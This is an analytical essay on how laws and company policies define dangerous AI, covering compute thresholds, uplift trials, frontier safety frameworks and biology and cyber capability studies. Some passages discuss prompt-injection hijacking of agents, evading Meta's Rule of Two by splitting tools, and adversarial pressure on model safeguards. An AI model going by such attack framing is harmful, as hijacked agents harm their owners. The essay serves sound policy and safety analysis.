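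Willison trusts this count more than measured performance. Vendors sell filters that they say stop 95 percent of such attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt independently has a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds exceeds 50 percent by the fourteenth attempt.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a rule for engineers. In any one session, an unsupervised agent may have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If an agent needs all three, a person must approve its actions, or there must be an equally reliable check. In Meta's example of an email assistant, the designer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from the real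 inbox, or have a person approve each message to a new recipient. Every option makes the assistant less useful, but an engineer can confirm from the design that one of them is in place.

In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison admires the rule but objects that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm even without private data. A hijacked agent might, for example, vandalize a public database. He adds that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. It would also remove private data as a component, since the rule would flag any agent with the other two. One of Meta's own example designs, a research assistant that browses the open web, would then need supervision.

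These are security design rules, not laws. They protect an agent's owner from an attacker, whereas laws on dangerous capability protect the public from what an AI helps its user do. Meta lists uplift to attackers among the threats its rule does not address.

The reasoning applies to those laws only where the user cannot supply the missing component. An attacker cannot supply the private data that an agent lacks, because getting that data is the purpose of the attack. But the novice who worked with the hypothetical System B could make up for its lack of internet access by using a browser.

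### The Romney bill

U.S. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act on December 19, 2024. It never became law, but it is an example of a legal test that requires every component to be present. The bill would have covered a model only if it met three conditions: its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, it was either general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear development, radioactive materials or cyber operations, and users in the United States could access it.

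A developer would have had to run a government-designed evaluation before deploying a covered model. A Commerce Department official could then have taken up to 90 days to review the model and could have forbidden its deployment. Anyone who knowingly deployed a forbidden model would have faced up to ten years in prison.

Three hypothetical models show where the test would have gone wrong.

| Model | Over 10²⁶ operations | General-purpose or for a hazardous field | Open to US users | Covered |
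|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Large public chatbot that gives no uplift** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Small distilled model skilled in biology** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Powerful model used only inside its developer** | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |

The chatbot is a false positive, but the error would have cost its developer fairly little: the price of an evaluation and perhaps three months of sales. The bill required the evaluation to compare a model's outputs with a "baseline risk", meaning a person's ability to create the same threat without any covered model. A chatbot that added nothing should have passed. The sponsors also promised a presumption of approval in their announcement, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* (Office of Senator Maggie Hassan).

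Missing the biology model is a more serious mistake, because nothing later in the bill would have corrected it. Its developer made it by distillation, training a small model on a large one's answers so that it acquires much of the same skill with far less compute. A model below the compute threshold would never have reached the evaluation that could have shown it to be dangerous. The senators could have closed this gap by covering any model designed for a hazardous field, regardless of compute. But the bill would then have covered every research tool in biology, including AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which took very little compute by the standards of large language models.

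The bill did not define "users", so it is unclear whether its standards applied to the internal model. If a company's own employees counted as users, the company would have had to follow the bill's standards for cybersecurity and adversarial testing. It still would not have had to submit the model for review, because the bill defined "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody. The company could have used the model in its own research for years without an official evaluation. That fits a bill meant to keep terrorists and hostile governments from misusing AI, but it does not address theft of the model or what the model might do inside the company.

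Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a later federal proposal that used 10²⁶ operations as its only criterion. Because that definition has no access requirement, it would cover the internal model as well as the chatbot, but it would still miss the biology model.

### Ways around a compute threshold

*Legal Considerations* warns that compute thresholds are vulnerable to Goodhart's Law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. A threshold can also decay without anyone trying to evade it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research finding that better algorithms contribute as much as a doubling of compute every nine months. If an ability takes *C* operations today, then after *t* months it takes

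*C* × 2^(−*t*/9)

A model that needs 10²⁶ operations now would need only about 6 × 10²⁴ in three years, far below an unchanged threshold.

Defenders answer that regulators can lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler note that regulators may sometimes need to raise it, for instance if models above it prove harmless or if cheaper chips bring small developers into its scope. Someone therefore has to decide quickly which way to move it. Ordinary American rulemaking takes several months to several years. Romney's bill only had the Commerce Secretary recommend changes to Congress at least every two years, and the later compute-only proposal would have required a joint resolution of Congress for any change. With a nine-month doubling time, a threshold left fixed for two years ends up more than six times too high.

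Some researchers would avoid constant revision by counting "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. Calculating the adjustment requires choosing a measure of performance and comparing old and new models on it. The count would then depend on a performance test and lose some of the simplicity that made it appealing.

Distillation, in which a small model is trained on a large model's answers, poses a harder problem. The EU's AI Act counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data toward a model's total. That includes producing the large model's answers but not training the large model, which takes much more computing, so a small distilled model would probably stay below the threshold. A rule that added the large model's training would cover the distilled model, but it would also cover every modest model trained on a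 chatbot's answers.

The better reply is that a distilled model needs a large one to learn from, so if the law covers the large one, officials can learn about the ability and prepare defenses before it spreads. This works only if the large model's developer falls under the same law, and it does nothing about specialized models that need no large teacher. Researchers once set MegaSyn, a drug-design tool, to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons agents.

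Caputo (2025) raises a different objection in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. Developers can now improve results by having a model reason for longer before it answers, which uses computing power after training has ended. Caputo argues that laws based on the scale of pretraining, the main training run on broad data, will become less effective as this approach spreads. He also suspects that pretraining is reaching its limits, but the objection doesn't depend on this, because a user can already ask a model the same question many times and keep the best answer.

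In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining compute. They argued that later fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent to the total and that counting it for every new version would be a burden. But they also cited estimates that improvements made after pretraining can help a model as much as increasing its training compute 5 to 20 times. Contrary to their advice, California's SB 53 also counts the developer's later training.

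A legislature could also leave a safety margin by setting the threshold at 5 × 10²⁴, which would cover models that a twentyfold improvement would make as capable as a 10²⁶ model. The law would then also cover many more harmless models. Caputo suggests monitoring the compute used for answers alongside other inputs, but developers rarely publish that information and users control part of it. Compute used after training is the most serious objection to a threshold based on training, because a total recorded at the end of training cannot include what users add later.

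Companies might also evade the count by splitting up their work. Suppose a developer trains one model for chemistry and another for planning laboratory work, each with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and then connects them. Together they exceed 10²⁶, but Romney's bill would have counted each model separately and covered neither. Heim and Koessler reply that evasion sacrifices capability, since with a given training method less compute generally means a weaker model. A company competing to build the best model would hesitate to weaken it, whereas it could lower a benchmark score with little loss. Regulators could also monitor training runs below the threshold and add up the compute of linked models, though they would first have to define when two models form one system.

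The agent rules face the same difficulty. A designer could give one agent the web browser and another the private files and the email account, so that neither has all three properties. But if the first agent passes web text to the second, the second is also reading untrusted content. Meta therefore tells designers to break the path from untrusted input through private data to outward action. An engineer who checks each agent's tools separately would miss that path.

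### The supercomputer controls

The United States has regulated computing by counting operations before. In the 1990s it required licenses to export powerful computers to countries such as China and Russia, and it measured their power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). MTOPS measures a machine's speed, whereas a training threshold counts the total operations performed. MTOPS was still a proxy. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, explained in its 1998 report *Export Controls* that a higher figure did not show how well a machine would run any particular application.

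Ordinary computers soon reached the limit. In January 1996 a civilian buyer in China could import a machine of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a license. The limit rose to 28,000 in August 2000 and to 190,000 in January 2002. Between 1993 and 2002 the White House revised the controls seven times and raised the limit nearly a thousandfold.

Buyers could also get around the limit by linking machines. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had linked readily available computers into clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time. One was at a research center in India, a country subject to the controls. Each computer fell below the limit, and the combination needed no license. GAO called the system ineffective, and the government and industry experts it consulted considered MTOPS an outdated and invalid measure.

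GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that the State Department thought clusters had made the controls pointless, but that a Defense Department analysis had found that a cluster did not match the capabilities of a single powerful machine. If that analysis was right, the operation count overstated what clusters could do.

GAO also criticized the rise to 190,000 MTOPS. The administration had justified it by predicting, based on information from industry, that ten named companies would sell computers that powerful by early 2002. When GAO contacted the companies, only one was making them. Frequent updates had kept the threshold from falling behind the market, but they also gave the computer industry repeated chances to loosen it.

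The government replaced its measure of computer performance more than five years after GAO first called it invalid. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) adopted "Adjusted Peak Performance", a better formula that still counted operations, in weighted trillions per second. The change carried out an international agreement from the previous December.

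The export limit on computers and a training threshold for AI become outdated in different ways. As chips improved, the export limit covered more and more ordinary computers, and their makers had good reason to demand an update. Better algorithms let capable models slip below a training threshold, and the developers of those models have no reason to complain.

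## The case for measuring uplift

Supporters of an uplift test argue that the law should regulate an AI model according to how much harm it adds. A chatbot that only repeats what a search engine would have found adds very little, because an attacker could use the search engine instead. The added harm is much greater if a small, cheap model teaches a novice to do what once took years of training. Supporters would therefore regulate the small model more strictly than the chatbot, even if training it took far fewer operations.

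An early version of the argument arose from a dispute over open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging these models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond existing technology such as web search. They concluded that research on misuse was not yet good enough to show how large the added risk was. This left open whether such models should be released, since they could still add risk that the research had not shown.

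Vaccaro and colleagues want to make the comparison a routine part of safety testing. They point out that current tests rely heavily on fixed sets of questions, and that most tests involving people ask them to judge an AI's output rather than attempt a task with it. Google, for example, asked specialists whether its Gemini models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The specialists could judge whether an answer was right, but not whether a novice could act on it. In red-teaming exercises, testers try to provoke a model into harmful output and typically stop once they succeed. They rarely check how far a motivated person would have got with a search engine.

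An uplift test also prevents most ways of evading a compute threshold. A developer can lower its operation count by distilling a large model or splitting the work between two linked models, but neither makes the result less helpful to a novice. To score low on uplift, the developer has to make the AI less useful for the harmful task. Safeguards do this, so they lower the uplift measured in a trial of the finished product, but they don't change the operation count. A regulator worried that thieves might copy the model and remove its refusals could ask for a second trial without the safeguards.

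### Running the experiment

Researchers first choose a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one, because they cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon. They then run the three conditions that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend: people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. People working without the AI can still search the web and use manuals, because taking those away would worsen their results and exaggerate the uplift. People working with the AI use the same interface as customers.

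Suppose the task is to write a workable plan for a laboratory procedure. Ten percent of the people without the AI succeed, the AI by itself succeeds in 30 percent of its attempts, and 50 percent of the people with the AI succeed. The uplift ratio is

U = 50 ÷ 10 = 5

Vaccaro and colleagues also define a synergy ratio, which divides the joint result by the better of the two separate results:

S = 50 ÷ 30 ≈ 1.7

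A synergy ratio above 1 means that people and the AI achieved more together than either did alone. If the AI had managed 50 percent by itself, S would be 1 and the participants might have done little more than copy its plans. U would still be 5, but the danger would extend to anybody able to type a request. If the AI had managed 80 percent by itself, the participants would have made its results worse, and a regulator who looked only at U would underestimate what the AI could do for a user who let it work alone.

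The result also depends on how people use the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to specify in advance how much practice participants get, whether they can return for repeated sessions, whether the model has tools or extra time to reason, and whether anyone has fine-tuned it. Where possible, researchers should vary these conditions to find out which ones raise uplift to a dangerous level. This answers the most serious objection to counting training compute, that the total cannot include what users add later, because a trial can include those additions if the researchers think of them.

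Trials are slow, however, and developers release models faster than anyone can recruit volunteers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest forecasting uplift from benchmark scores:

U ≈ β₁ × (benchmark 1) + β₂ × (benchmark 2) + …

Researchers would estimate the weights, β, from earlier models that had been through both the benchmarks and a human trial. For a minor new version, a developer would run only the benchmarks, with another human trial as a spot check or if the forecast crossed a set level. In practice, a cheap performance test would come before the expensive uplift test. Researchers have little data to fit the formula to so far, since the same paper lists only nine public evaluations of AI on harmful tasks, four of which lack uplift figures.

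### Ratios and differences

The uplift ratio is easy to explain, but it can rank two dangers in the opposite order from the plain difference in success rates.

| | Without the AI | With the AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard task** | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 points |
| **Easier task** | 40% | 80% | 2 | 40 points |

Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should worry safety researchers. Only the hard task would meet that threshold. But if 1,000 people attempted each task, the AI would add 40 successes on the hard task and 400 on the easier one. The number of extra successes is the number of attempts multiplied by the difference in success rates, which cannot be calculated from the ratio alone.

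The ratio also has a ceiling, because success rates can't exceed 100 percent. If 40 percent of people can already do a task unaided, the ratio is only 2.5 even if everyone succeeds with the AI. A law with a threshold of 5 would not cover any task that more than 20 percent of people can do unaided, however much the AI helped the rest.

The difference has the opposite weakness, which matters more for catastrophes. Suppose a kind of attack succeeds once in 10,000 attempts without AI and once in 100 with it. The difference is less than one percentage point, well below a threshold of 10 percentage points, but the ratio is 100. If such attacks had succeeded about once a century, and people kept attempting them as often as before, they would now succeed about once a year.

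Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio partly because it has no units, so researchers can compare a task scored by accuracy with one scored by speed. The ratio works for success rates but less well for marks, because it depends on where the marking scale starts. Suppose graders give plans an average of 30 marks without the AI and 60 with it, for a ratio of 2. If every plan earned 20 of those marks for clear presentation, leaving them out gives 10 and 40, for a ratio of 4. The gain is 30 marks either way, and the change in marking doesn't affect anyone's ability to carry out the plan.

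If some people succeed with the AI and nobody succeeds without it, the ratio of the two success rates is infinite. That is a good reason to look harder, but it doesn't show the size of the effect. The ratio is the same for an AI that helps one novice in 1,000 complete the task and an AI that helps 800 in 1,000, although the first raises the success rate by 0.1 percentage points and the second by 80.

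A zero in a small trial may also be due to chance. If 20 percent of novices could do the task unaided, a group of ten would still have no successes about one time in nine. A single success in the group using the AI would then make the ratio infinite, even if the AI had not helped. Regulators should therefore ask for the ratio, the difference and the raw counts. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that developers publish the scores from all three conditions with confidence intervals, which would let anyone calculate the ratio and the difference.

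### How companies word their thresholds

AI companies adopted the language of uplift before lawmakers made much use of it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, which evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' safety policies and finds that nine set capability thresholds. Several of these thresholds depend on how much a model would help someone make a weapon. The two most detailed current examples are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European legal requirements. The other rows of the table use the wording METR quoted in December 2025.

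| Threshold | Whose ability | Task | Baseline | How much help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, known weapons** | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, a chemical or biological weapon | None stated | "Significantly help" |
| **Anthropic, novel weapons** | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | Design and deploy a new weapon from start to finish | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Takes the place of a world-leading specialist |
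| **OpenAI, tier 2** | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
| **OpenAI, tier 3** | An expert, or the model itself with tools | Develop a novel threat, or complete the whole production cycle | None stated | Enables the expert, or needs no human |
| **Google DeepMind, version 3.0** | Actors with low to medium resources | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | No generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
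| **Microsoft, high risk** | An expert, or someone with a science education | A novel threat for the expert, a known one for the other | Public information, for its lowest tier | "Meaningful uplift" |
| **Meta, critical risk** | Ranges from small unskilled cells to well-resourced experts | Chemical and biological attack scenarios | Implied by "uniquely" | "Uniquely enable" the attack |

Not every company uses this approach. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, so their thresholds are closer to performance tests. Amazon's policy concerns models that could guide malicious actors toward such weapons. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* added "Tracked Capability Levels" in April 2026 to catch less extreme risks sooner.

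Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, revised in May 2026, is the most complete of these. An earlier version covered models that could "substantially uplift" state weapons programs with moderate resources, which left testers to decide what was substantial. The current threshold depends on whether a model could save a team with millions of dollars from having to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The weapon must be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Nobody could test this by experiment, but a panel of experts would at least have a specific question to answer.

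The same policy sets a figure for uplift in AI research. One way to reach its threshold for AI that speeds up this research is for progress to double compared with the pace without significant help from AI, which is an uplift ratio of 2 with a stated baseline. Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation caused much of the doubling and that the trend would lead to still faster progress. The company sets no such figure for weapons, probably because it can observe its own research every day and has no similar record of people making weapons.

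OpenAI's thresholds shift from uplift to performance as the danger rises. A model meets Tier 2 for cyberattacks if it gives "substantial capability uplift" to small organizations. It meets Tier 3 if, with tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or can carry out novel attacks when given only a goal. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the similar "Critical" threshold in an older policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The announcement described what Astra could do but did not compare it with a baseline. A comparison would add little for ordinary users, few of whom could attempt such an attack unaided, but it would matter for an intelligence service that already employs people to find unknown flaws.

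The evidence companies use also differs from the wording of their thresholds. OpenAI starts with tests that measure proxies for a threshold, and explains that a high score does not prove that the model has crossed it. It then considers expert opinion and other evidence before making an overall judgment. According to OpenAI's safety report *ChatGPT agent*, the company treated that product as having reached the "High" level in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. An uplift threshold can therefore trigger safeguards before anyone has demonstrated uplift. The drawback is that the people making the judgment, rather than the published definition, decide which products qualify.

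### What the wording leaves open

None of the weapons thresholds in the table gives a number for uplift. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 policy, objects that the policy's biological threshold could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. In a country with a million people who have the relevant background, the first reading means 100 potential attackers and the second means a million. OpenAI describes its newer framework as a system that "quantifies" capabilities, but it kept the same wording for this threshold.

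Meta's word "uniquely" raises a different problem, because if two companies each release a model that would enable the same attack, neither model enables it uniquely. Such a model could still trigger some precautions, since Meta's lower thresholds refer to the level of uplift instead.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a broader assessment published by SaferAI in December 2025, scored twelve company policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 percent, so the industry's inexperience explains only part of the shortfall.

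The finding most relevant to uplift is that every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. Thresholds often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Without a risk tolerance, a company has no principled way to decide how much uplift is "significant". A fivefold increase in the chance of a disaster may be tolerable if the original chance was one in a billion, but not if it was one in a hundred.

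These scores measure written commitments, and a company may test its models more carefully than its policy requires. Anthropic has also replaced the policy that SaferAI scored. In the new one, Anthropic argues that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that developers should instead make a strong overall argument for safety. This is reasonable while the tests are improving quickly, because a company that had committed to a method in 2023 would now be using a poor one. The drawback, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

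The drawback becomes serious once a law relies on the policies. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework, but the SaferAI assessment notes that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that a company ignored "meaningful" assistance if the company had never defined the word. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring companies to define risk tiers in terms of capabilities and make them "measurable", as quoted by METR.

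SaferAI's researchers also found that several companies judged their risks relative to competitors', which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. Anthropic now uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for the argument that its systems pose relatively less risk given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. This analysis compares its systems with other AI rather than measuring what a novice gains over a search engine. When the argument plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model's absolute risk is significant, even if its marginal contribution is small.

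### From company policy to law

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, has argued that the legal definition should include capability. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for the 10²⁶ threshold. In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model to cross it. She cites projections by Epoch AI, a research group, that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A definition meant for a handful of unusual systems would then impose audits and reports on hundreds, many of them harmless by the standards of the day.

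Maldonado proposes that Congress direct the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to write a "dynamic" definition. CAISI would base it on the capabilities relevant to the harms the law addresses, consult the private sector, and update it regularly.

This is a case for measuring capability, but it does not settle whether to measure uplift. CAISI could satisfy the proposal with a performance test, such as an exam about pathogens, without recruiting volunteers. Maldonado does not mention uplift, though she praises the EU's AI Act for defining high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models. That definition could diverge from uplift over time. Suppose a model that greatly helps novices is among the most advanced in 2026. If better models overtake it by 2028, a definition based on the frontier would no longer cover it, even though it would still add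 as much to what novices can do with a search engine.

The more immediate difficulty is that CAISI would have to invent the measurements. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, raises this objection to a proposal that OpenAI published in June 2026, under which CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release. The objection applies equally to Maldonado's proposal. Khan finds no agreed method for evaluating AI's ability to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Loss of control and AI that improves itself are even harder to evaluate. Implementing a single sentence of OpenAI's proposal can therefore take several years of work.

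As a precedent, she cites a 2022 law in which Congress required companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks. Four years later, officials still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident. If Congress displaced state AI laws before CAISI had working tests, it could replace rules that function with a definition that nobody can yet apply.

Khan's analysis also implies a limit on how quickly a definition can change. An agency can revise voluntary guidance freely, but before changing a binding rule it must generally give notice, invite comments and justify the change. Those steps protect companies from arbitrary decisions and make it harder for the largest ones to shape the rule in private. They also take time, so a definition with legal force could not keep up with every advance in AI in the way Maldonado hopes.

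The lack of measurements is a reason to develop them, and Khan does not argue that lawmakers should settle for counting operations instead. She accepts that CAISI will need help from AI companies, which employ most of the people who know how to test frontier models. But she wants the agency to publish its methods, have them independently validated and keep the final say over their content. Otherwise the companies would help write the tests used to decide whether their own models are dangerous. They could lower the measured uplift without changing the model, for example by choosing easier tasks for the people without the AI or less persistent volunteers for the group with it.

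## Whether components predict what an AI can do

The two camps first disagree on a factual question, which is whether an inspector can tell from an AI's components what people will be able to do with it. If so, lawmakers could skip the months of human trials. Supporters of component tests have to show that components track real ability closely enough for the rule's purpose. An imperfect match can be good enough, because a rule that only picks out models for a closer look can include many harmless ones and still work. Opponents have to show that component tests are wrong often, or wrong in a direction that defeats the rule's purpose, since an occasional counterexample is not enough to reject them.

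The dispute over computing power is mostly about how fast the count goes out of date. Researchers have begun to compare knowledge, skills and tools with the abilities they are supposed to predict, and most of that work dates from 2026.

### Scoring hazardous knowledge

Nobody can open a model and look for knowledge of pathogens, so testers set it an exam, usually with four possible answers to each question. Unlike in an ordinary exam, a correct answer counts against the model, because a higher score means more hazardous knowledge. The best result a developer can honestly hope for is about 25 percent, which a model that knew nothing would get by guessing. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, then

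score = *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 4

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve commercial models on 3,773 such questions in biology and chemistry. In chemistry, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 44.0 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79.5 percent. Solving for *k* suggests that the older model knew about 25 percent of the answers and the newer one about 73 percent, which is a wider gap than the one between their raw scores.

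Jin and colleagues also adjust for difficulty. They assume that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

P = 0.25 + 0.75 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 62.5 percent chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 91 percent if the model's ability is two units higher and falls to 34 percent if it is two units lower. An empty or unreadable reply counts as wrong, so when a filter blocks a question, the model is scored as if it didn't know the answer.

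Most of the questions cover ordinary science and come from two science benchmarks and a Chinese college entrance exam. Only 304 of the 3,773 are specific to a hazard. When Jin and colleagues rescored the models on those alone, accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points on average and by as much as 7.3. Eleven of the twelve models did worse, so the full exam had overstated what most of them knew about hazards.

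This matters more for a rule with a pass mark than for one aimed at the most knowledgeable models. With a pass mark of 75 percent, a model that scores 77 on the full exam counts as dangerous, though it might score only 73 on the hazardous questions. The second kind of rule depends on rank, and the rankings on the full exam and on the hazardous questions had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 means identical. The check is much weaker for biology, which supplied only 39 of the 304 questions.

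A model that knows more might still be no more useful to an attacker. Jin and colleagues put 200 open-ended questions to each model and had another AI, GPT-4o-mini, grade how actionable the answers were. When the models did answer, GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 69.6 out of 100 and GPT-5.5 averaged 72.8, a tiny difference for two models so far apart on the exam. But the grading may have obscured a larger difference. GPT-4o-mini scored answers 18 points higher than three human experts did, and it was more generous than other AI graders to models from its own GPT family.

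An exam also doesn't measure safeguards. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost the same overall knowledge, but when an AI playing the attacker pressed them over five rounds, Claude scored 90 out of 100 for holding its safeguards and DeepSeek scored 60. Much of Claude's lead came from replies that never reached the user, probably because a filter outside the model stopped them. In conversations with no missing replies, Claude scored 69. In Sun and colleagues' terms, the system withheld knowledge that the model had.

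Some public ratings count general ability against a model too. In the dashboard that Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, describe, users combine a safety score *s* with a general capability score *c*, both out of 100:

score = *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

Users choose the weight *w*. With *s* at 80, *c* at 60 and *w* at one half, the model scores about 57. If its next version behaves no worse but *c* rises to 80, the score drops to 40. That penalty makes sense if more capable models do more damage when they misbehave. It also assumes that general ability predicts dangerous ability, and a model that improved only at mathematics would lose points too.

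### Two studies of novices

Two studies from February 2026 tested whether an AI's knowledge helps beginners in biology. Each compared people who had AI models and the internet with people who had only the internet.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) set problems that participants could finish at a computer. Most of the researchers came from Scale AI, an AI data company, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47 people, who could program, typically did one long problem each, either with AI or without it.

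*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in a real laboratory. The research organization Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to the two groups and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resembled stages of making a virus. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, but they could try each one as often as they liked. The models they used had no safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests.

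| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Work** | Written, coding and planning problems | Hands-on laboratory tasks |
| **Participants** | 57 | 153 |
| **Time** | Up to 13 hours on the longest problems | 39 sessions of four hours |
| **Success without AI** | About 5% of answers | 5 of 76 people (6.6%) finished the core tasks |
| **Success with AI** | Over 17% of answers | 4 of 77 people (5.2%) finished the core tasks |
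| **Effect, with 95% interval** | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | Ratio of success rates 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The two effects in the last row are on different scales. Odds are successes divided by failures, so multiplying the odds by 4.16 raises a 5 percent success rate to about 18 percent. The paper's abstract describes novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but the uplift ratio U is roughly 3.5 (interval about 2.4 to 5.3).

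The computer study found gains on seven of its eight sets of problems. In one virology exam, novices scored 5.1 percent without AI and 27.7 percent with it, while specialists without AI scored 22.2 percent. The exception was a long virology problem on which the AI group scored 53.4 percent and the group without AI scored 58.2 percent. Everyone had received the scientific paper the problem was based on, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the AI's advantage. Part of the instructions was also missing, so the result is weak evidence, but it is consistent with a model's knowledge adding little for someone who already has the right document.

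In the laboratory, the AI group did better on some tasks than the headline result suggests. In growing cells, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. After pooling the tasks, they estimated that AI would multiply success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

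### Why the gains need not carry over

A correct answer completes a computer task, but it leaves most of the laboratory work still to do, because somebody has to handle the cells without contaminating them and recognize when they look unhealthy. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. People probably learn these skills better by watching than by reading.

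Novices also have trouble telling good advice from bad. For one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the other group, but its requests were correct no more often. One wrong ingredient can spoil several days' work, so a single error can matter more than it would in an exam.

Novices using a model don't benefit from all of its knowledge, even on tasks without laboratory work. In another of the computer study's exams, the best model working alone scored 49.2 percent, while novices with AI scored 25.3 percent. More practice might narrow that gap, but laboratory participants who used AI more heavily were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

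A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), compares the two studies and infers that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. This is the natural reading, although the contrast is smaller than the figures of 4.16 and 0.79 suggest. The ratios of success rates are about 3.5 against 1.4 for a typical task, and the intervals overlap slightly. The studies also had different participants and measures of success. The same review cites research concluding that AI models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. That research assessed the models' guidance, while the laboratory trial gives some idea of how far a novice may be from acting on it.

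A knowledge test would have flagged the models in the trial, because leading models already outscored experts on biology exams. Whether that would have been a false positive depends on how much uplift the law allows. The trial is good evidence that those models don't give novices a fivefold gain in laboratory work, but it doesn't rule out a twofold gain.

### Single exercises and whole networks

Cybersecurity allows a cleaner comparison because testers can simulate a whole attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, uses both isolated exercises, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in one target, and simulated networks called cyber ranges, in which it must carry out many such steps in sequence.

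AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results from April 2026 for Anthropic's model. The model succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level isolated exercises. It was also tested on a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt.

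A month later the gap was wider for another model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest isolated tasks on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI lifted a limit on how much text the model could process. Yet it completed The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 attempts.

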